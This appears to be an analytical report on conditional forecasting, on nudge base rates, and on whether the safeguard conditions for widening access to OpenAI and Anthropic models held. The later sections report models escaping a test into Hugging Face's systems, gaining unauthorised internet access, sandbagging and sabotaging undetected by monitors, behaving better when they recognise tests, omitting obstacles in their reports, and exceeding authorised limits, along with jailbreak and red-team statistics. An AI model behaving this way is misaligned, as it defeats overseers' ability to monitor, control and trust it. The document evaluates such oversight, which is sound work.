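Suppose a forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that the ministry will attempt its expansion to 500 clinics and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the preconditions will hold. The forecaster puts the chance of success at 80 percent if they hold and 20 percent if they do not. An expansion that nobody attempts cannot succeed, so the overall chance of success is

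0.60 × (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.30

The same numbers give the chance of each possible ending:

| Ending | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody attempts the expansion | 40% |
| The preconditions hold and it succeeds | 24% |
| The preconditions hold and it fails | 6% |
| The preconditions are missing and it succeeds | 6% |
| The preconditions are missing and it fails | 24% |

Once payment records confirm that the ministry has started, the top row drops out and the forecast should rise to 50 percent. It should then rise to 80 percent if inspectors verify the preconditions, or fall to 20 percent if they find them missing, even though the treatment stays the same throughout.

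Real inspectors make mistakes. The inspector described earlier passes 95 percent of ready sites and 10 percent of unready ones. A pass from that inspector would raise the forecast from 50 to 74 percent, and a fail would lower it to 23. A check also moves the forecast less when the preconditions matter less. If success were 55 percent likely with them and 45 percent without, even a perfect inspection would move the forecast by only five points.

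Two people can give the same forecast for different reasons. A second forecaster might also arrive at 30 percent by being 90 percent sure that the ministry will start but giving the expansion only a one in three chance if it does. Once the ministry starts, the first forecaster should say 50 percent and the second 33. *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, an announcement from the online forecasting platform Metaculus, gives this as a reason to ask about the parts separately, so that people can discuss and score their differences.

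### Writing the question

The question "Will the ministry's expansion succeed by the end of 2028?" resolves No if patients at the new clinics don't improve, but also if the ministry never releases the money. A forecaster who said 80 percent because they trusted the treatment would get the same bad score in both cases, even though only the first case tested the treatment. Anyone who later used the answers to judge similar treatments would count abandoned plans as medical failures.

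On Metaculus, a conditional pair links two yes-or-no questions, called the parent and the child. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. When the parent resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the branch that did not happen instead of scoring them. For the ministry, the parent could ask whether at least 50 new clinics will treat a patient by 30 June 2027, and the child whether recovery rates at the new clinics will reach a stated level. If the clinics never open, forecasters lose no points for predicting that the treatment would work there.

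If the parent question asks whether the ministry will start with all its preconditions met, the No branch combines expansions that started without their preconditions and expansions that never started. In the example, the chance of success in that branch is 6/70, or about 9 percent, while the chance for an expansion attempted without its preconditions is 20 percent. A separate question about attempts without the preconditions should include a rule that it will be annulled unless the ministry starts and the inspectors report that a precondition is missing.

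Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question turned out to be false, and resolves it as ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts. If the clinics opened but the training records were lost, a question conditional on trained nurses should therefore resolve as ambiguous, which matches the verdict "not shown". The question writer can avoid this by making the condition a published inspection result, but forecasters would then be predicting success given a pass, which is a weaker condition than trained nurses.

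Metaculus also warns against questions with no clear route to No. "Will it emerge that clinics opened with untrained nurses?" can resolve Yes after a scandal, but if no reports emerge, either the nurses were trained or nobody looked. A better question would name an inspection report and its publication date, and state what happens if the report never appears. For its most important questions, Metaculus appoints a person or group in advance to decide the answer. Questions about preconditions are good candidates for this approach, provided the judges do not work for the programme.

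Forecast questions also need a rule for late starts. If the ministry opens its clinics a year late, a fixed deadline leaves patients less time to recover, so the deadline should fall a set time after opening, such as 12 months.

Annulment wastes some of the forecasters' work. In the example, only 30 of every 100 questions conditional on an attempt with its preconditions met would be scored. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* proposes that traders in prediction markets instead bet on each combination of decision and result, with no bets cancelled. A forecasting platform could do the same with the five endings in the table. Exactly one of them will happen, so every forecast gets a score, and anyone can calculate the conditional forecast as 24/(24 + 6), or 80 percent. This works less well for unlikely conditions, because a small error in a small number can change the ratio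 a lot.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal claim

A forecast may put the chance of success at 80 percent with the preconditions and 20 percent without them. Meeting the preconditions would not necessarily raise the chance by 60 points, because places that meet them may differ in other ways, as the well-run clinics did in the earlier discussion of fidelity.

Suppose half of all districts are well run. The preconditions hold in 90 percent of the well-run districts and 10 percent of the others. Well-run districts succeed 87.5 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, whether or not the preconditions hold. Then

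success where the preconditions hold = 0.90 × 0.875 + 0.10 × 0.125 = 0.80

success where they do not hold = 0.10 × 0.875 + 0.90 × 0.125 = 0.20

The forecasts are exactly right even though the preconditions have no effect on success. If the ministry paid for training in a badly run district, the chance of success there would still be 12.5 percent.

The blogger Dynomight makes this argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. Futarchy is a proposal to make decisions by comparing conditional prediction markets. Dynomight points out that people with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death a little, if at all. The 56 percent figure is therefore useful for betting on whether a stranger will survive the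 year, but not for deciding whether to buy vitamins.

Hidden information creates the same problem. If officials privately know which districts have good managers and open clinics there first, forecasters should expect those clinics to do well, even if opening early does nothing for them. Dynomight quotes the economist Robin Hanson's 2013 warning that a decision can reveal what the decision-makers know.

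*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) analyses forecasts that can change whether their own condition occurs. For example, a forecast of 20 percent without trained nurses may lead the ministry to train them. The forecast would have been useful, but nobody would then find out whether 20 percent was accurate.

If the ministry uses forecasts to decide and always chooses the option with the highest predicted chance of success, forecasters may score better by misreporting their beliefs, according to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021). One remedy is to choose partly at random, giving every option some chance of being picked, and to adjust forecasters' scores for those chances. A ministry could do this in a limited way by randomly choosing some unready districts to receive help meeting their preconditions, then asking forecasters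 how much the help will improve results.

An official who cannot randomise should treat conditional forecasts like any other observational data. Knowing how a programme works also helps, because writing out its causal steps will show that a clinic without the drug cannot treat anyone, so at least that precondition has an effect of its own.

### What happened to nudges in government hands

A forecaster usually puts a number on the last of the three forecasts by starting from a base rate, meaning how similar programmes have done before. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, show how misleading a published base rate can be. They compared two sets of randomised trials of nudges, which are light changes to how people receive a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. One set was 26 trials published in academic journals. The other was 126 trials by two US government "nudge units",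 covering more than 23 million people and including unpublished trials.

The nudges in the journals raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points in the government trials. Before releasing these figures, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict them. Most of these people were academics, students, or staff of governments, charities and companies.

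| Percentage points | Government trials | Journal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average effect | 1.4 | 8.7 |
| Median forecast, everyone | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Median forecast, 66 academics | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Median forecast, 28 nudge unit staff | 1.95 | 3.3 |

Nudge unit staff's forecasts were close for the government trials but far too low for the trials published in journals. In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) suggest that each group extrapolated from the trials it saw most often. Researchers who had run more field experiments also forecast more accurately. Their median forecast for the government trials was 3.5 points among those who had run at least five, compared with 5.0 among those who had run none.

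Most of the 7.3-point gap seems to come from selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than from poor delivery by governments. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academics were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial if none of its results were statistically significant. Journal trials were also small, with a median of 484 people per nudge compared with 10,006 in the government trials, and a small trial usually reaches significance only when it finds a large effect. Correcting for the unpublished trials lowers the journal average to 3.9 points, which closes about 60 to 70 percent of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. For example, journal trials more often used face-to-face contact, which tends to have larger effects than a letter.

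The share is uncertain because the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7.6 points. The working paper had concluded that publication bias could account for the whole gap. A later analysis of a different collection of nudge studies, *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), also finds a large exaggeration, with a corrected average of 0.17 standard deviations, about a third of the published average of 0.53.

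DellaVigna and Linos collected one measure related to implementation. They asked researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, how close each nudge was to the one they had wanted to run. Journal trials averaged 4 and government trials 3, but the rating did not significantly predict the size of the effect. This is weak evidence that implementation doesn't matter, because the rating covers compromises in design and reflects little about whether the letters arrived. The government trials also did not repeat the journal trials, so the comparison cannot show how much any particular nudge's effect shrank.

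Both averages describe nudges that were carried out. Cities later used a tested message after only 27 percent of the trials described earlier, so a forecaster estimating the lasting effect of a newly tested message might start nearer to 0.27 × 1.4, or about 0.4 points. This figure is rough because the two studies cover different sets of trials.

### What implementation records add to a base rate

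Suppose a forecaster finds 100 past expansions like the ministry's, of which 30 succeeded. Without implementation records, the base rate is 30 percent. If records show that 40 of the 100 were never attempted, the base rate for an expansion that has begun is 30 out of 60, or 50 percent. Suppose the records also show that the preconditions held in 30 of those 60 expansions, and that 24 of the expansions that met them succeeded. A forecaster who knows that the preconditions hold this time can then start from 80 percent.

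Records from real programmes can shift a forecast this much. In the Stages of Implementation Completion data described earlier, 35 percent of all sites went on to serve a client, compared with 93 percent of those that had finished preparing.

Splitting the cases also leaves fewer in each group, which makes each group's success rate less certain. With 24 successes out of 30, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 60 to 90 percent. If the records contain only certificates from managers, a "preconditions held" label may show little more than that the paperwork was complete.

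None of the studies described here tested whether giving forecasters implementation records makes them more accurate. The success of the nudge unit staff suggests that it might, but DellaVigna and Linos believe that the staff had no systematic estimate of their own units' results, and the staff may have differed from the academics in other ways. It is also unclear whether forecasters can tell which programmes will do best. Across 14 nudges, the median forecasts rose with the actual effects, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

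Detailed knowledge can also fail to beat a crude rule. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reanalysed these forecasts and found that the behavioural scientists expected an average effect of 4.98 points from nudges whose actual average was 1.61. Predicting no effect for every nudge would have been closer to the average. Any test of implementation records should therefore include simple rules like this for comparison.

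To test whether the records help, researchers could give them to a random half of the forecasters and compare the two groups' Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If the records let forecasters correctly put the chance of success at 80 percent on half the questions and 20 percent on the other half, their average score falls to 0.16, and about 56 independent questions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If the records justify forecasts of only 60 and 40 percent, the average falls to 0.24 and the test needs about 750 questions. No single ministry runs that many expansions, so researchers would have to pool questions from many programmes.

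## On what conditions has access to AI models been widened, and did they hold?

AI developers also use staged access, giving a new model first to a few selected users and then to wider groups. The usual condition is that the safeguards are good enough to stop people from using the model to cause serious harm and to stop the model from causing it unprompted. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on this condition in September 2026. It published many test results but had not published beforehand what results Astra needed to achieve. An evaluator can therefore describe Astra's safeguards in some detail and still not know whether the condition held.

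### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text. It released only the smallest of four versions to the public because it feared that people would use the largest for spam, fake news and impersonation. It promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months. In the meantime, it shared larger versions with selected research partners. It released the second version to the public in May, the third in August and the full model in November.

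OpenAI listed what it would consider before each release, such as signs of misuse and how easily others could copy the model, but it set no level of misuse that would make it stop. By November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and had built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. OpenAI did most of this checking itself, though its partners also ran studies.

OpenAI kept its promise to revisit the decision after six months. It is "not shown" whether misuse was rare enough, because people who use a model to write spam have no reason to report it, and the public did not yet have the full model. Two graduate students had also published their own version of the same size in August, so OpenAI no longer controlled access to models like it.

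OpenAI published GPT-2 as files that anyone could copy, so it could not later restrict or withdraw access. Developers run many newer models on their own servers and can withdraw them, so a mistaken decision to widen access is easier to correct.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected users. It later released another model, Fable 5, to the public. A US government order suspended Fable 5 in June, and it became available again after Anthropic added safeguards.

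As with Cruise's driverless taxis, the suspension alone does not show whether the preconditions held at the release. To judge the return, an evaluator would need results from the same test of Fable 5 before and after the change, with a pass mark set in advance. Based only on the sequence of events, the verdict is "not shown" for both the release and the return.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved partners in June and released it to the public in July. A stage like this can reveal faults that ordinary users would run into, but it hardly tests the safeguards against misuse. If 1 person in 1,000 would try to use the model for crime, a random group of 20 users would have about a 2 percent chance of including such a person, and approved partners are probably more trustworthy than a random group. A million public users would include about 1,000 such people.

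Developers have to test their own safeguards by attacking them, which they call red-teaming. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says that before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to do what it should refuse. OpenAI also added classifiers, separate systems that look for signs of abuse. These preparations are reasonable, but without a required result they do not show that the public release met its condition.

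### What OpenAI's rules required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the conditions for the company's newer models. It concerns severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical.

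In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Under its framework, OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also meet this condition during development, because it could do damage before anyone outside the company has access. The framework does not put a number on "sufficiently", but it calls for OpenAI to choose a measure of effectiveness and a threshold for each safeguard. Those thresholds would make the condition much easier to check, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing them.

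OpenAI makes the deployment decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation or decide without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. By contrast, the operator of a new US reactor needs a finding from the regulator before it can load fuel.

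The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep stronger safeguards than the rival's. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI did not rely on this exception and claimed that the safeguards were sufficient.

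### GPT-6 Astra reaches the gate

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later.

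| Question | Answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Who received it first? | A limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. A small group of testers was to get the advanced cybersecurity functions first. |
| What was the condition? | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm |
| Was there a published threshold? | Yes for rating the model's abilities, but no pass mark for the safeguards in the framework, the August announcement or *Path to Astra* |
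| What was the evidence? | Tests of refusals, of the model's respect for restrictions, and of monitoring |
| Who verified it? | Mainly OpenAI, with some outside testing |
| When did access widen? | From 3 September 2026, in several steps |

The framework also sets an earlier condition. OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 version did not specify them, and OpenAI said then that it expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

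In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reports that it then paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, and afterwards continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back a large training run for a future version of Astra until 28 August, when it said new safety and security requirements were in place.

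Whether this met the rule depends on when Astra counted as Critical. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, OpenAI could continue even smaller-scale development only if it had already specified the standard. If the duty began on 1 September, OpenAI had more time to write one. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards must do, such as "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model, but not how reliably they must do it. The verdict on this condition is "not shown". An evaluator could settle it with a dated copy of the standard and a list of the work that continued.

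The evidence for release also needs dates. When OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September, it was still running a new wave of red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at launch two days later, describes new rounds of automated red-teaming as complete. OpenAI may have finished them in those two days, but a developer should declare safeguards sufficient only after finishing the tests meant to show that they are.

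### Is 91.5 percent enough?

In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The condition concerned the remaining risk, and a large improvement over an earlier model does not establish that this risk is low enough. Astra is also better at hacking, so each failure could do more damage.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt is independent, the chance that Astra refuses all ten is

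0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.41

so at least one of the ten gets through about 59 percent of the time. For Sol, at least one would get through more than 99 percent of the time. To keep an attacker's chance below 5 percent over ten attempts, a model would have to refuse about 99.5 percent of requests.

Real attempts are not independent, because someone who fails with one trick may learn from it, and ten versions of a trick that Astra recognises may all fail. OpenAI ran a separate test in which automated attackers adjusted their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models. This test is closer to what a determined criminal would do, so a pass mark for it would be more useful than one for single requests.

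The 91.5 percent figure could also make Astra look less safe than it is. The prompts were designed to break models, so ordinary requests would lead to far fewer failures. The jailbreak tests in the system card also leave out the classifiers and other protections that OpenAI uses in its public service. If a classifier caught 95 percent of the requests that Astra fails to refuse, only about 0.4 percent of attempts would succeed, and an attacker with ten tries would have about a 4 percent chance of success. But if the prompts that get past Astra also tend to get past the classifier, the true chance would be much higher. OpenAI would have to test both layers together to measure it.

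Part of Astra's lead over Sol reflects how OpenAI chose the test if the 59 percent comes from prompts written to defeat earlier models. OpenAI explains in the system card that attacking programs wrote the prompts in one set of tests for that purpose, so the earlier models were expected to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which is a good precaution against a model that has merely learned one attacker's habits.

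Setting a refusal threshold before the tests would have required OpenAI to explain why a particular rate was low enough, given the other safeguards, before it knew Astra's score. This would not have resolved all of these problems. Neither the framework nor the announcements before launch contain such a threshold, so the verdict on the safeguards against misuse is "not shown".

### Can OpenAI catch Astra if it misbehaves?

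OpenAI also had to guard against harmful actions that no user had asked for. It gave the models very hard hacking tasks based on the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident, and added honeypots, which are fake targets that tempt a model to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the honeypots in 56 percent of tests, while Astra did so in none.

By the rule of three, 100 independent tests without an attempt would give an upper limit of 3 percent on the rate of attempts, and 1,000 would give 0.3 percent. Those limits apply only to situations like the test. OpenAI built this test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra's clean record is weaker evidence about unfamiliar temptations. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning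 is correct, but an evaluator should use the 3 September version to judge how OpenAI presented its evidence at release.

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose it never breaks a rule when it knows that it is being tested. Then

rate seen in tests = share of tests it does not recognise × rate outside tests

A model may follow a rule whenever it recognises a test, and break it as often in unrecognised tests as in ordinary use. If such a model breaks the rule in 1 percent of all tests and recognises half of them, its rate outside tests is 2 percent. If it recognises 90 percent of them, the rate is 10 percent. OpenAI lists models' awareness of being tested among the limits of its alignment tests, which measure whether a model follows its instructions and restrictions.

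Monitoring is supposed to catch failures that testing misses. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI responded that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that most of the findings came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

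That reply concerns how often Astra misbehaves, but the monitors are meant to deal with the misbehavior that still occurs. If a High or Critical model is able and inclined to undermine safeguards, the framework requires the argument for those safeguards to be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". Astra showed some of the ability, at least when told to use it. OpenAI deployed the monitors more widely and said it was still investigating, but that does not show they would work against a model that could evade them. This condition is also "not shown", and the evidence against it is stronger than the evidence against the condition on refusals.

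### What the UK tests add

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later ran GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, through its hardest simulated attack on a company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute put the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

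Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent under the same conditions. Those conditions differed from public use. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, relaying the Guardian, reports that the institute had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's and had no security team watching for intruders. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the researchers intended, although the models had no login details.

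The institute thought its results were more likely to understate the models' abilities than overstate them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter limits and that users needed separate verification for its cybersecurity functions.

OpenAI's refusal tests measure whether a user can get Astra to help with an attack, while the British institute's simulation measures what Astra can do if nothing stops it. The simulation results support OpenAI's decision to rate Astra Critical and make a safeguard failure more worrying, but they don't show how often the safeguards fail. They also became public about two weeks after GPT-6.2's release, so they can't show what OpenAI knew when it opened access to either model.

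### GPT-6.1 Astra and the later releases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If so, the model did not meet the condition for release, and the check prevented its release. The evidence is fairly strong, because a company gains little by announcing that its newest product failed a safety test, but it does not show how badly the model failed or what score would have been enough.

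Other models and products kept arriving. The dates below come mostly from the release and safety pages of OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol, and always-on agents called dots that run on GPT-6 Astra |
| 7 October | GPT-6 "for everyone" in ChatGPT |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity work |
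| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| Late November | GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat tab |

Part of this expansion was a new kind of work for Astra, which a count of users would not show. Dots are agents that are always on, so they have more chances to go wrong than a chatbot that answers one question. The framework requires OpenAI to review its safeguards again if a new feature makes the existing safety reports no longer applicable. OpenAI added an appendix on dots to Astra's system card the day they came out. The appendix suggests that OpenAI considered the change, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards still worked after it.

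Price also affects who uses a model. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's standard price. A criminal who can afford five times as many attempts poses a greater risk, even if the same people are allowed to use the model.

On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. If the halt began within a few days of the incident, it was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. The release was not necessarily a breach, because the halt applied only to the most capable models and did not cover public use. But an evaluator should ask whether OpenAI had finished testing GPT-6.1 Sol before the halt, and whether the fault affected any controls the release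 relied on.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating in self-improvement. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI made both models available at launch to paying ChatGPT subscribers and to developers, and that Sol cost a quarter as much as Astra.

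The High rating for self-improvement did little to restrict the release, because for that ability the framework requires High-standard security controls, such as protection against theft of the model, but no specific safeguards on public use. The cybersecurity condition mattered more, and some of the evidence on it had worsened. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's admissions that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen in places, that both models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitoring in some tests. OpenAI adjusted both models' refusals in response to the jailbreak results.

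Without a fixed pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those declines stayed within a margin of safety or took the models below the level OpenAI considered sufficient in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the day of the launch, so outside readers could object only after access had widened.

### Required reviews between stages

OpenAI has moved towards clearer preconditions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these would be safety cases like those California requires from driverless-car companies. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

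OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, states that a model needs a safety review to advance from one of three stages to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. During internal deployment, employees use the model while OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. During external deployment, the public uses it, and OpenAI must guard against misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

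The middle stage, internal use by employees, is useful because it is closer to real use than the sandbox but does not expose the public. It also brings new risks, since employees can let a model use the internet, internal messages and the company's code. Finding no problems in the sandbox therefore does not establish that internal use is safe. Trouble-free use by employees is also weak evidence of how the model will respond to criminals.

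A required review makes release conditional, but an evaluator can check it properly only if its preconditions were written down in advance. OpenAI published the statement one day after launching GPT-6.2, so it does not by itself show that GPT-6.2 had passed each review. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that its reviews can stop a release.

OpenAI also said its Control Room system can stop research work within 35 seconds of an order. A time limit like this would make a good precondition because an inspector could time it. OpenAI announced the system on 9 November, but an evaluator would also need to know when it began working, because since at least August OpenAI had been developing a model it would rate Critical.

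### Evidence, permission or a timetable?

For each step that widened access, an evaluator should ask what would have happened if the evidence had been worse, because an event that precedes a step does not necessarily justify it.

| Step | What came before it | Verdict on the main condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full release | Monitoring for misuse, partner studies and a promised six-month review | Not shown |
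| Fable 5, return | A government suspension and added safeguards | Not shown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public release | About a month with approved partners | Not shown |
| GPT-6 Astra, release | OpenAI's own tests and declaration | Not shown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned release | Internal tests that the model reportedly failed | Did not hold, so OpenAI waited |
| GPT-6.2 models, release | OpenAI's own tests, with some results worse than before | Not shown |

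GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of evidence controlling a decision, because bad results changed what was decided. OpenAI also responded to evidence in August, when it delayed Astra's training after an incident and a worrying evaluation. It is harder to say that evidence controlled Astra's release. OpenAI had evidence, but without a pass mark, nobody outside the company can say which results would have stopped the release.

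A government official who lets a model return may have seen convincing tests, but may also have considered the economy, foreign competition or the limits of the law. Permission is evidence about the safeguards only to the extent that the official would have refused if they were weak, so the evaluator should ask for the test results behind it. Similarly, we cannot tell how GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards performed just from knowing that somebody approved 20 partners for the model.

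Access sometimes widens on a set date. OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026 and replace it with GPT-6.2, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free up computing power. Retirement moves the remaining users onto the newer model whether or not anyone has learned more about its safety. If GPT-6.2 developed a serious problem in mid-December, the sensible response would be to keep the older model running longer, so retirement ought to have its own precondition.

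### Too fast or too restrictive?

OpenAI has serious reasons for widening access quickly. It wants the benefits of AI to be broadly available, and it argues that delay in cybersecurity also harms people. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief period in which defenders can use advanced models to find and fix flaws before similar tools become widely available to attackers. If that is right, keeping Astra from everyone would leave flaws for criminals to find later.

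This is a better argument for giving the model to defenders than to everyone, and OpenAI's first step partly reflected that. General users could get help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security, but OpenAI blocked the creation of attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Testers were to get the advanced functions first, then trusted users in a programme called Daybreak. The argument also depends on defenders repairing what they find, because a month of early access does little good if a hospital takes a year to install the fix.

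Critics of haste doubt that OpenAI should rely so heavily on its tests. Thezvi praised the company for admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement but did not expect its precautions to be enough if they were most needed. He also argued that scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's meant OpenAI was losing ground, because evaluations become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. The earlier calculation supports his argument if the share of recognised tests rose, since the same score would then hide more misbehaviour, though how much it hides is unknown.

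California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the figure of 80 depends on what counts as an incident. OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are evidence against the broadest version of the charge, but not against the narrower complaint that it released models before showing that their safeguards were sufficient.

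Restriction also has critics. One user quoted by TechRadar complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model usable for cybersecurity research and that none of the newer ones came close. A single complaint is weak evidence, but OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately intended, and warned that they could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and some tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

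An evaluator should count wrongly blocked requests as well as successful attacks, because a model that refuses everything would pass any refusal test but help nobody. OpenAI could state in advance the highest rates of successful attacks and wrongly blocked requests it would accept, then report both rates together. If it could not meet both limits for the general public, it could still meet them for a smaller group of verified defenders, whom it would have less reason to block.

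Competition makes every developer's decision harder, because a company that waits alone may lose customers. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, an area where Astra had become weaker. The proposal does not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

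## How could preconditions be checked when access to an AI model is widened?

An evaluator can check what an AI developer's safety policy promises and what the developer did. The promises are easier to check because many large developers publish them. An evaluator can read a policy to see whether its conditions are specific enough to test, but usually needs evidence from inside the company to tell whether they were met on the day access widened.

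### Rating the policies

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated the safety policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored each policy from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept. A policy scored 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention the subject.

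Anthropic's policy scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33. Cohere's scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied its competitors' best-scoring clause on every criterion would score 54 percent.

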